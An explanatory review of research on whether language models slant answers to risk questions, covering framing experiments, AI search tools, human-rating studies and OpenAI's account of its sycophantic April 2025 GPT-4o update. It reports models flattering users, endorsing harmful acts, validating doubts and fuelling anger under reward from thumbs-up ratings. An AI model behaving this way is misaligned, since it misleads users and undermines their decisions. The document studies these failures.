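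When the multiple-choice question was neutral, the models chose the right category 55–62% of the time. When the question named the right category, accuracy rose to 70–90%. When it named or pointed toward a wrong one, accuracy fell in seven of the nine models and rose slightly in the other two. The answers generally moved toward the suggestion, even though the facts of the case hadn't changed.

The question itself influenced the models more than slanted background information did. Their accuracy was 67–85% when the researchers asked a neutral question but added a fact that pointed toward a wrong category, and 28–61% when the question named the wrong category. The models did better with the slanted fact than with no added fact, so these facts may also have contained useful hints. If the pattern extends to risk questions, the word "dangers" in a question about caffeine could influence the answer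 more than an earlier remark that coffee makes a relative nervous.

That condition is quite uncertain. The models in this test replied with a word or a letter, so they had no room to reason or qualify their answers. Caffeine also has real dangers, so a question about them doesn't name a wrong answer the way "Is this a consumer question?" does.

Mentioning harm can also change a model's decision without making it more cautious. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used variations on a classic psychology problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the opposite wording, the first programme lets 400 people die for certain, which is the same outcome.

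All six models chose the certain outcome less often when the wording was about losses. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. People also tend to gamble more to avoid a loss. A model that grew more cautious at any mention of death would have chosen the certain outcome more often with the loss wording.

The researchers also let the models read cards about each option, covering details such as its costs, side effects and worst case. Every model's gap was smaller with a limit of two cards than without cards. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 11 with a limit of two, and to 4 with a limit of four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with a limit of two, but was 66 with a limit of four. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better information, because most of the cards' content counted against the gamble and the prompt's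 format changed once cards were available. The same seven cards were available under both wordings, but the models chose which to open, so they didn't all see the same evidence.

Chandramouli and Gernand also describe a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on high-stakes matters, stating the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The type of recommendation changed in about a third of the matched sets, mostly by moving to or from an uncertain answer and less often by reversing. The drop in agreement on medical questions may have followed the same pattern. If so, negative wording mainly changed how confident the models sounded about a treatment and seldom led them to condemn it.

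### Questions that determine the search results

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the facts, but AI search tools find their own, and the wording of the question affects which pages they find. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these tools, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. Its results are the closest to direct evidence on risk questions.

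The researchers searched for the complications of 28 medical procedures, from breast biopsies to hernia repair, using up to three wordings for each. Google and Perplexity both tended to return a list. Google's answers gave figures on how rare the complications were for only 4% of the queries, and Perplexity's for 5%. Google's answers mentioned that the procedure had important benefits for 6% of the queries, and Perplexity's for 10%, even when the pages they drew on emphasised benefits over very small risks. The missing frequencies matter more than the missing benefits, because without them nearly all these answers have the same fault as the one-sided caffeine answer.

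Wong and colleagues did not run matching searches for the benefits of each procedure. A tool that left figures out of every answer would have produced the same low percentages. Their results therefore show that the answers to risk questions were one-sided, but not that asking about risk made them so.

Another part of the study did use opposite questions, such as "Why is hysterectomy dangerous?" and "Why is hysterectomy safe?" The researchers measured what share of all the web pages cited in the two answers appeared in both. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. Two answers that each cite seven pages and have two in common would score 0.17. Some of the difference between the two answers' sources may be ordinary variation, since a search tool can also cite different pages when someone repeats the same question.

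The choice of pages was only part of the problem. When asked why a double mastectomy is dangerous or why it is safe, a tool could cite the same page of pros and cons both times and take only the points that suited the question. Yun and colleagues gave their models a fixed set of abstracts. Answers to opposite questions shared almost as many citations as repeated answers to the same question, but their verdicts differed slightly more often.

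Wong and colleagues also searched for 13 diagnoses that most doctors regard as controversial. When they entered only the condition's name, both tools always mentioned the controversy. When they asked for its symptoms, Google's answers mentioned it 56% of the time and Perplexity's 69%. Asking for symptoms assumes that the condition exists, and the answers often left that assumption unchallenged.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, studied false assumptions of this kind more directly. They collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models turn them into patients' questions designed to trick other models. According to Yun and colleagues, leading models corrected the false assumption less than half the time. The questions were deliberately difficult, so models probably fail less often on ordinary ones.

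Some of the myths are too pessimistic and others are too optimistic. One question is based on the myth that everyone with colorectal cancer will need a permanent colostomy bag. Another is based on the myth that the hepatitis B vaccine helps people recover from liver cancer, when it prevents infection and doesn't treat cancer. A model that accepts these myths will frighten the first patient and give the second false hope.

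Outside medicine, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked nine AI search systems 168 questions on contested issues. Many of the questions lean one way, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position the question implied. Among the "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write a long report, the rate of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot.

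A long report should pass this test easily, because one statement on each side is enough and GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements. Short or rambling answers are more likely to fail, and an answer made up entirely of neutral statements also counts as one-sided. Copilot and Google's Gemini had the two highest rates of one-sided answers, and only about one in eight of their statements was relevant to the question. That left roughly five relevant statements per answer for Copilot and three for Gemini, so few statements could have counted for either side.

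Venkit and colleagues interpret the results as sycophancy and give an example in which GPT-5 wrote one-sided answers to both the pro and the con version of a debate. The percentages can't confirm this interpretation, because they count an answer as one-sided whether it supports or rejects the question's assumption. For example, a report that only rebutted the claim about alternative energy would also count as one-sided.

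### Summaries, where nobody asks about risk

If language models generally favoured bad news, they would do so even when nobody asked for it, for example in summaries. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then compared the sentiment of each summary with that of the original. The sentiment changed category (positive, neutral or negative) in 26.42% of cases. UC San Diego's own article on the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives the figure as 26.5% and says that the models introduced a positive slant.

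The detailed figures are less clear. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, covers four models, puts the overall rate at 21.86% and breaks the changes down by type. Adding the figures for each type gives the following percentages of summaries that were more positive or more negative than the original.

| Model | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative | News, more positive | News, more negative |
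|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6 | 7.3 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7 | 23.8 | 16.4 | 9.8 |

For reviews, three of the models show almost no tilt and Phi-3 shows a negative one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models seem to have toned down praise. The modest positive tilt is in the news summaries. The later version added models that may behave differently, but in these figures much of the movement is toward neutral, which fits Krasitskii and colleagues' finding that preference training flattened the tone of summaries.

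The positive slant is clearer in the study's purchase experiment. Seventy people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The paper calls this a 32% increase, but it is an increase of 32 percentage points, or over 60% in relative terms.

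The researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes in sentiment, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version's figures, only 1.4–2.2% of review summaries changed from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows that a strongly slanted summary can affect people's decisions, but not that typical summaries are strongly slanted. The selection may also explain much of the emphasis on positive framing in the university's article.

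This evidence doesn't rule out a negative slant on risk questions. Summary requests don't specifically call for good or bad news, so a model could write even-handed summaries and still list only hazards when someone asks about dangers. But the evidence does make it less likely that any such slant arises simply because language models write negatively about everything.

### Saying "no" too often

Some researchers use the term "negative bias" differently, to mean a tendency to answer "no" too often to yes-or-no questions. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same questions in two formats, one requiring a yes or no and the other offering two lettered options with the same meanings. The models leaned more toward the negative answer when they had to say "no" than when they could pick a letter, so the bias seems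 to come more from the form of the reply than from pessimism about the subject. It was strongest when a model lacked the knowledge to answer.

On questions about danger, a bias towards "no" can work against the claim, because "no" is the reassuring answer. An unwarranted "no" to "Is caffeine dangerous?" gives false reassurance, while the same answer to "Is caffeine safe?" raises a false alarm. A bias towards "yes" has the opposite effect. A model with that bias would tell one person that caffeine is dangerous and another that it is safe. It would seem to give both what they were looking for, even if it had never learned to prefer bad news or to guess what a user wants.

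Kim and colleagues' models mostly did better on yes-or-no questions when the right answer was "yes", which suggests a bias toward "yes", the opposite of what Song and colleagues found. The studies may not conflict, because Kim and colleagues always supplied the facts of the case, and Song and colleagues found that relevant context generally reduced the bias toward "no". Either bias could distort a test that used yes-or-no questions about risk. Asking open-ended questions about dangers and benefits avoids this problem.

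### Five explanations for a negative answer

Suppose an assistant with access to a search engine answers "What are the dangers of caffeine?" with an alarming list that doesn't indicate how likely or serious each danger is. Training on ratings is one of several possible causes, and more than one may contribute. The table gives an observation that would support each cause.

| Explanation | Supporting observation |
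|---|---|
| Following the instruction | The answer gains doses and frequencies when the user explains that they are deciding whether to give up coffee |
| Associations in pretraining text | The pretrained model's answers about dangers and benefits already differ as much as the finished model's |
| Retrieval of matching pages | The slant disappears when the questions about dangers and benefits come with the same set of pages |
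| Accepting a presupposition | "Why is caffeine so dangerous?" gets an alarming answer, but "Is caffeine dangerous?" gets a balanced one |
| RLHF | The slant grows when the model is trained on human comparisons and shrinks when the same comparisons have their labels swapped |

Wong and colleagues favour something close to the first explanation. They argue that the tools interpret patients' questions too narrowly and literally, whereas a doctor would infer that someone asking about complications wants to know whether the procedure is worth having. If adding a sentence about the user's purpose is enough to produce a balanced answer, the model could already give one and had treated the original question as a request for a list. That result would not show where the model learned the narrow reading, which could have come from example answers or from raters who marked down anything that strayed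 from the question.

For search tools, the retrieval explanation has the most direct support and would be easy to test further. A researcher could save the pages that a tool finds for "Why is hysterectomy dangerous?" and for "Why is hysterectomy safe?", then give the model each question with each set of pages. The slant comes from the pages if the answers are alarming whenever the model has the first set, and from the model if they are alarming whenever the question mentions danger. The double mastectomy example suggests that both would contribute.

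Associations from pretraining are harder to isolate because they can attach to the subject or to the form of the question. The pretraining data may include many alarming pages about caffeine. The model may also have learned that the words "the dangers of" usually come before a list of hazards, whatever the subject. Asking about a made-up substance would help to separate these two effects. The researcher would write a fact sheet with equal amounts of good and bad news about the substance, then ask the model for its dangers and its benefits. Pretraining text about caffeine could not affect the answers, so any remaining slant would have to come from the wording of the question or from later training. Testing the pretrained model on the same fact sheet would show how much of the slant was present before later training.

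The plain caffeine question assumes only that caffeine has some dangers, so accepting that presupposition can't explain an excessively alarming answer. It is a plausible explanation when the question assumes too much, as in "Why is caffeine so dangerous?" A question about something harmless is a clearer test. Asked about the dangers of keeping coffee in a blue tin, an assistant that accepts the presupposition would invent a danger, such as toxic paint, instead of sensibly replying that the colour makes no difference.

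That leaves RLHF, which these paired-question tests can't confirm or exclude, because every model in them had already finished its training.

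## Experiments with people: what users ask for and how they rate the answers

Researchers wrote the questions in the paired-question tests, but real users choose their own words. Training on ratings can also reward a one-sided answer only if the people who read it approve. The fullest evidence on how people word their questions and whether they approve of one-sided answers comes from research on web search. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants, with caffeine as the main topic. They preregistered 14 of the studies, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

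### What people type

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including the health effects of caffeine, and wrote a search term they would use to learn more about each. A research assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated the caffeine terms from 1 (more about risks) to 7 (more about benefits). Only a quarter of the terms leaned towards risks or benefits. People with a lower opinion of caffeine were more likely to search for its risks, but the correlation was 0.13, so prior beliefs accounted for less than 2% of the variation in wording.

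The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, among 713 other people who each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they already believed. Others may have done so without realising or admitting it, but the result suggests that most slanted searches come from people who want to find something out.

Similarly, 26% of the 73 most common caffeine searches on Google leaned toward risks or benefits, so the claim about risk questions concerns a minority of what people ask about caffeine. Because the correlations are weak, a model that treated the word "dangers" as a sign that the user was afraid would often be wrong.

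### What one-sided results do to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky next chose the search terms for participants, so that people's earlier opinions could not explain differences in their later beliefs. Participants searched Google for the benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both, and then rated its health effects on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 5.06 after searches for benefits, 4.43 after searches for both and 3.51 after searches for risks. The gap between the benefits and risks groups was 1.08 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Five other topics showed gaps in the same direction, from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

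The researchers tested whether the assigned words alone had caused the gap in beliefs by putting people in a positive or negative frame of mind. They gave 251 people one of the three caffeine terms but showed everyone the same balanced results. Beliefs did not differ, so the content of the results must have caused the original gap.

One-sided search results can also change what people do. In one experiment, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

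A chatbot's answer had similar effects. In a study of 774 people, participants read an answer that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had written to one of two opposite prompts. Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation. For caffeine, the article reports a highly significant gap of 0.1. The size and the significance can't both be right, because a gap that small would need thousands of participants to be that significant, and only about 190 read about caffeine.

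The ChatGPT answers already mentioned the other side. For example, the one about caffeine's benefits warned that too much could cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Evidently, a sentence of qualification does not always stop an answer from shifting readers' views in the direction of the question.

When people chose their own words, the effect was much smaller. Leung and Urminsky had 751 people rate caffeine before and after a Google search. Half chose their own search term and half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial approval was associated with 0.64 extra points of final approval among those who chose their own term and 0.55 among those given one. The direction of the search term explained only about 7% of the link between earlier and later beliefs in the first group, so people mostly kept their earlier beliefs for reasons that had little to do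 with how they searched.

A slanted search can still weaken a belief. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, searching online reduced belief in a piece of misinformation whatever goal participants were given. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe it and were told to look for support. A likely reason for the difference from caffeine searches is that a search for a false rumour turns up pages debunking it, whereas a search for caffeine's risks turns up true statements about them. Skill also affects which pages people view. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, people with a negative prior belief viewed fewer pages that contradicted it if they were poor at finding health information, and more if they were good at it.

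Users do little to correct the slant themselves. In a study of only 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs about caffeine. The gap between people who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87 when researchers asked them beforehand to imagine what the opposite search would have found.

### Broader answers, rated just as useful

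If people want the side they asked for, they should be less satisfied with an answer that also covers the other side. Leung and Urminsky tested this four times. In the first test, 333 people typed a caffeine search into a custom search engine. Without telling them, the researchers showed them Google's results for their own term, for caffeine's risks, for its benefits, or for both risks and benefits. People who saw results for both rated them about as useful and relevant as people who saw results for their own term rated theirs.

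The other three tests compared ordinary results with broader ones. The gaps in standard deviations are calculated here from the published test statistics.

| Topic and tool | People | Belief after ordinary results | Belief after broader results | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and thinking ability, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
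| Age and thinking ability, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

Higher numbers are more favourable to caffeine or to the abilities of older people. The broader results changed beliefs in every case but never significantly changed ratings of usefulness or relevance.

The chatbot study is the most relevant. Participants wrote a question about how age affects mental ability, and ChatGPT answered it under one of two hidden instructions. One asked for the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other asked for a balanced view with pros and cons and several perspectives. Both limited the answer to about 250 words, so the broader answers could not be rated higher just for being longer. Readers found the broader answers no less useful than the others.

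These usefulness scores are some evidence against the claim that ratings teach models to be one-sided. A reward model fitted to them would score narrower answers barely higher, if at all, than broader ones, so optimising a language model against it would not make one-sided answers more common.

However, with 793 people, the finding of no significant difference is compatible with a true preference of about 0.2 standard deviations for the narrow answer, or one of similar size for the broad answer. If one person rated a narrow answer and another rated a broad one, a preference of that size for the narrow answer would give it the higher score about 56% of the time. That is as large as the effect of any single feature in the analysis of Anthropic's comparisons, and large enough for optimisation to amplify.

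The narrow answers may not have been very one-sided. The instruction was to be relevant and accurate, and a neutral question would often have drawn a fairly even answer. A sharper test is possible with data that Leung and Urminsky already have. In another study, 674 people searched for the health effects of a food or drink they had chosen, but the search engine ignored their wording and randomly showed results about either its risks or its benefits. Average usefulness was similar for both, which counts against a general appetite for bad news. What the claim predicts is an interaction: people who typed a question about risks should have rated the risk results higher than the benefit results, and people who typed a question about benefits should have done the reverse. The researchers have posted their data publicly, so others could check, although slanted search terms may be too few for a firm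 answer. (The article gives the effect on beliefs in this study as 1.97 standard deviations, but its own test statistic implies about 0.35.)

Broader answers are not always better. Leung and Urminsky give the example of someone who wants the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower and doesn't need to know its height. Listing pros and cons also doesn't make an answer balanced. If ageing mostly harms some mental abilities, an instruction to find advantages could leave readers too optimistic. None of these studies measured whether beliefs became more accurate.

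In the caffeine studies, some of the negativity may also have come from the web pages themselves. People who saw Google's results for their own search term ended up about as negative as those who saw results for caffeine's risks, even though most of these terms were neutral. Google's results for popular caffeine searches were also more negative than its results for a broad search. An AI search tool that summarised those pages faithfully would sound alarming even if it had not been trained on human ratings.

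### A rating, a thumbs-up and a choice

Participants in these experiments read one set of results and rated its usefulness. Developers who train on human ratings usually collect a different kind of feedback, and the differences affect what a model can learn.

| Signal | What the person has seen | What it mainly records |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness rating | One complete answer | Whether the answer served its purpose |
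| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One complete answer | A reaction strong enough to make the person press a button |
| Comparison | Two answers to the same prompt | Any difference, including a slight one |
| Choice of chatbot | One or more conversations | How the person expects the next conversation to go |
| Click on a headline | The headline but not the story | Curiosity about the story |

Even if people rate the one-sided and balanced caffeine answers as equally useful when they see them separately, they could prefer either one in a direct comparison. They might choose the balanced answer because seeing both makes it obvious that the one-sided answer leaves out how rare the deaths are, which someone who reads only that answer has no way of noticing. Or, having to pick between two answers they find useful, they might choose the one-sided answer because it gets to the dangers faster.

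Thumbs-up data has a different weakness, because most readers never rate the answer. Suppose one reader in ten is delighted by a one-sided answer that confirms a fear of caffeine, and the other nine find it slightly less useful than a balanced answer. The two answers could be equally useful on average, but if only delighted readers press the button, the one-sided answer gets nearly all the thumbs-ups.

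There is some direct evidence that people choose chatbots for reasons other than usefulness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. Asking only about usefulness might therefore have missed most of what drew them to it.

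What people say they prefer can also differ from what they choose when the choice has consequences. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experimental design that measures both. Participants talk to a chatbot with either ordinary or more sycophantic instructions, then rate how useful and how enjoyable the conversation was. Next, they choose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing that the choice will be carried out for a random 1% of participants. The same design would suit risk questions, with a one-sided chatbot compared to a balanced one.

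### Being told one was right

The best evidence that people reward a chatbot for siding with them concerns quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models, from the generation of GPT-4o, answered three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice
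- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all with the verdict that they had
- 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

The article's headline figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time, which is 48 points higher and more than double the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user 51% of the time and the human figure was zero, so a relative increase could not be calculated. On the harmful acts, the models' rate was 47%. The headline figure is the average of 48, 51 and 47, rounded to 49.

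The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers used only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. Individual readers may well have disagreed with the ruling. The researchers report that their conclusions hold when they use crowdworkers' judgements instead.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of affirmation. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the effect in each experiment, in points on seven-point scales.

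| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varying the tone | Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
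| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The effects on people's judgement did not depend on whether the reply was warm or neutral, or on whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

Readers thus gave higher marks to the answer that left them less willing to repair a relationship. In the live chat, the quality gap was about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the published margin of error. By the same conversion as before, about 59% of the time a randomly chosen person whom the chatbot had affirmed would give a higher rating than one it had criticised. The caffeine arithmetic assumed a similar figure, 60%, but for a preference for one-sided answers rather than affirming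 ones. A preference this strong for narrow answers would almost certainly have shown up in Leung and Urminsky's chatbot study, which had nearly as many participants.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism. All the participants lived in the United States, and the experiments recorded what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they used the model again or made up with anyone.

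Some users resent constant agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects reports from ChatGPT users. Some found its validation supportive, but others, especially those who wanted accuracy, complained that its feedback was worthless because it approved of everything. However, users have to notice sycophancy to be put off by it, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

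### Being told about a danger

These results may not apply to risk questions. Users reward a chatbot that says they were right, which protects their good opinion of themselves and excuses them from an awkward apology. By contrast, news that coffee may harm the heart is unpleasant and implies that they should give something up.

In experiments reported in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, participants favoured sources biased toward good news, apparently because they enjoyed the news and not because they found the sources more credible. They also believed positive predictions more readily than negative ones. A coffee drinker with these tendencies would give a lower rating to an alarming answer about coffee.

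A warning can still affirm what a user already believes. A man who often tells his wife that she drinks too much coffee will enjoy a long list of hazards, because it supports what he has been saying and doesn't require him to give anything up. Someone who has already quit caffeine may enjoy the list for a similar reason. Cheng and colleagues' results are a reasonable guide for these users.

The experiments on quarrels do resemble the one-sided caffeine answer in that both involve omission. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view, and readers didn't mark them down for this. Users may also fail to mark down an answer that leaves out how often a harm occurs, because they don't know the information is missing. One-sided answers would then survive training on ratings without anyone preferring them.

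### Clicks on bad news

Another argument for the first link is that bad news attracts people whether or not it flatters them. The strongest evidence is from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for each story by showing different ones to random visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%.

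Those changes are relative to a low click rate. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would add about 32 clicks per 100,000 showings. That is useful to a publisher with hundreds of millions of showings, but it is weak evidence about any one reader's taste.

The kind of negativity also matters. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate and anger made no clear difference, but words associated with fear lowered it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A list of caffeine's dangers is more like the frightening headlines than the sad ones. In a later analysis of Upworthy's tests, *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, negative language about groups the reader did not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for the reader's own groups. Bad news seems more appealing when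 it is about someone else, which also fits the example of the man with the coffee-drinking wife.

Upworthy's results may not generalise. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative wording, with large differences between platforms. In its five experiments, the effect depended on the reader's purpose. People looking for credible information suspected that negative headlines were trying to manipulate them and were less inclined to read on, while people looking for entertainment sometimes found the same headlines more appealing. Most people who ask an assistant about the dangers of a drug or a drink presumably want credible information, so they might disapprove of an answer with an alarming tone.

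Even where bad news attracts clicks, those clicks don't show that readers would rate it favourably, because people click before they have seen the story. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt. Robertson told PsyPost, in *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*, that during the pandemic she kept returning to bad news although she knew it made her feel worse. Researchers quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* point out that even readers who say they want more positive news consume more of the negative kind. The headline experiments would be directly relevant to an assistant trained to keep people reading or asking follow-up questions, but they are much less relevant to a reward model fitted to judgements of finished answers.

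Averages also hide differences between people. In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) tracked the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that some were consistently more drawn to negative stories than others. *Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* reports similar differences in surveys from the United States, Canada and Sweden. These differences partly persisted over time, though the situation also affected people's choices. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings would average these preferences, so ratings from people who seek out alarming answers could offset ratings from people who avoid them. However, an assistant might learn to tell the two groups apart, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

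## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what developers have reported since

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was so agreeable that the company began to withdraw it three days after finishing the release. Williams and colleagues had trained a model on ratings from simulated users, whereas OpenAI used ratings from real users of ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week.

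### From release to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on the night of 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and covers the training in much more detail.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT had been praising almost any idea a user put to it, and that users had seen it support delusions and destructive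 plans.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, it said, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

### A new signal in the reward

The second account explains how the feedback entered the training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight on each signal shapes the resulting model.

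The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the ratings had likely amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

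In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models, so the new part of the April update seems to have been the extra reward signal. OpenAI doesn't say in either account how much weight the signal had.

The reweighting formula shows how changes that each seem harmless can cause problems when combined. In an invented example, the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 below candid ones, and a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.8 above. The base policy agrees 40% of the time, and β is 3.

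| Reward | Overall gap in favour of agreeing | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.30 | 21% |
| 80% primary, 20% thumbs | −0.08 | 34% |
| 60% primary, 20% thumbs, 20% another signal with the same lean | +0.14 | 50% |

Training still makes agreement less common than it was in the base policy when either addition is made alone, but more common when both are made, even though the primary signal penalises agreement as much as before.

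### Why the tests missed it

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying how models mirror users and encourage emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

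OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company assesses such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It therefore judged the model partly by the kind of signal that the update had added to the model's training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should earn more of them in a trial, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering.

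Expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model because trial users had responded well to it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial users' approval is compatible with the later complaints, because a user may enjoy one compliment on a business plan but realise by the tenth that every plan gets the same compliment. A slant in answers about risk would be harder to notice through repetition. Most people who ask about the dangers of caffeine probably ask once and have no other list of hazards to compare with the answer. User complaints, which exposed the April update within days, might therefore never reveal that an answer about caffeine is one-sided.

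### Doubts, anger and negative emotions

In its first account of the update, OpenAI described only answers that were too flattering, agreeable or supportive. In its second, OpenAI reported that the update tried to please users by flattering them and also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The GPT-4o update is the closest example from a deployed model of negative content that user ratings may have helped to produce. It weakens the objection that training a model to please people would only make it more positive. Someone who is furious with a colleague may want to hear that the colleague is a bully, and may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that says so.

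However, OpenAI published no transcripts or count of such answers, so it is unclear whether they were common or a small part of a problem that was mostly praise. The company explained the rise in sycophancy as a whole and did not trace these answers to the thumbs data in particular.

The list also doesn't mention fears or questions about risk. "Validating doubts" might mean agreeing with someone who doubts their own ability, their partner's honesty or the safety of a vaccine. A user who writes "I'm sure coffee is slowly poisoning me" has also expressed a doubt, and the April model might well have agreed. The question "What are the dangers of caffeine?" gives the model much less evidence of a doubt to validate. Applying OpenAI's report to that question means assuming that the model would infer a worry and then reinforce it.

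### How much one case can show

Outsiders could see that ChatGPT had become more sycophantic, but only OpenAI could see what had changed in the reward, so its statement that user ratings probably contributed is valuable. The statement is consistent with the theory, since agreement increased after a signal that favours it gained influence. It also concerns a major commercial product, whereas most of the training experiments used small open models.

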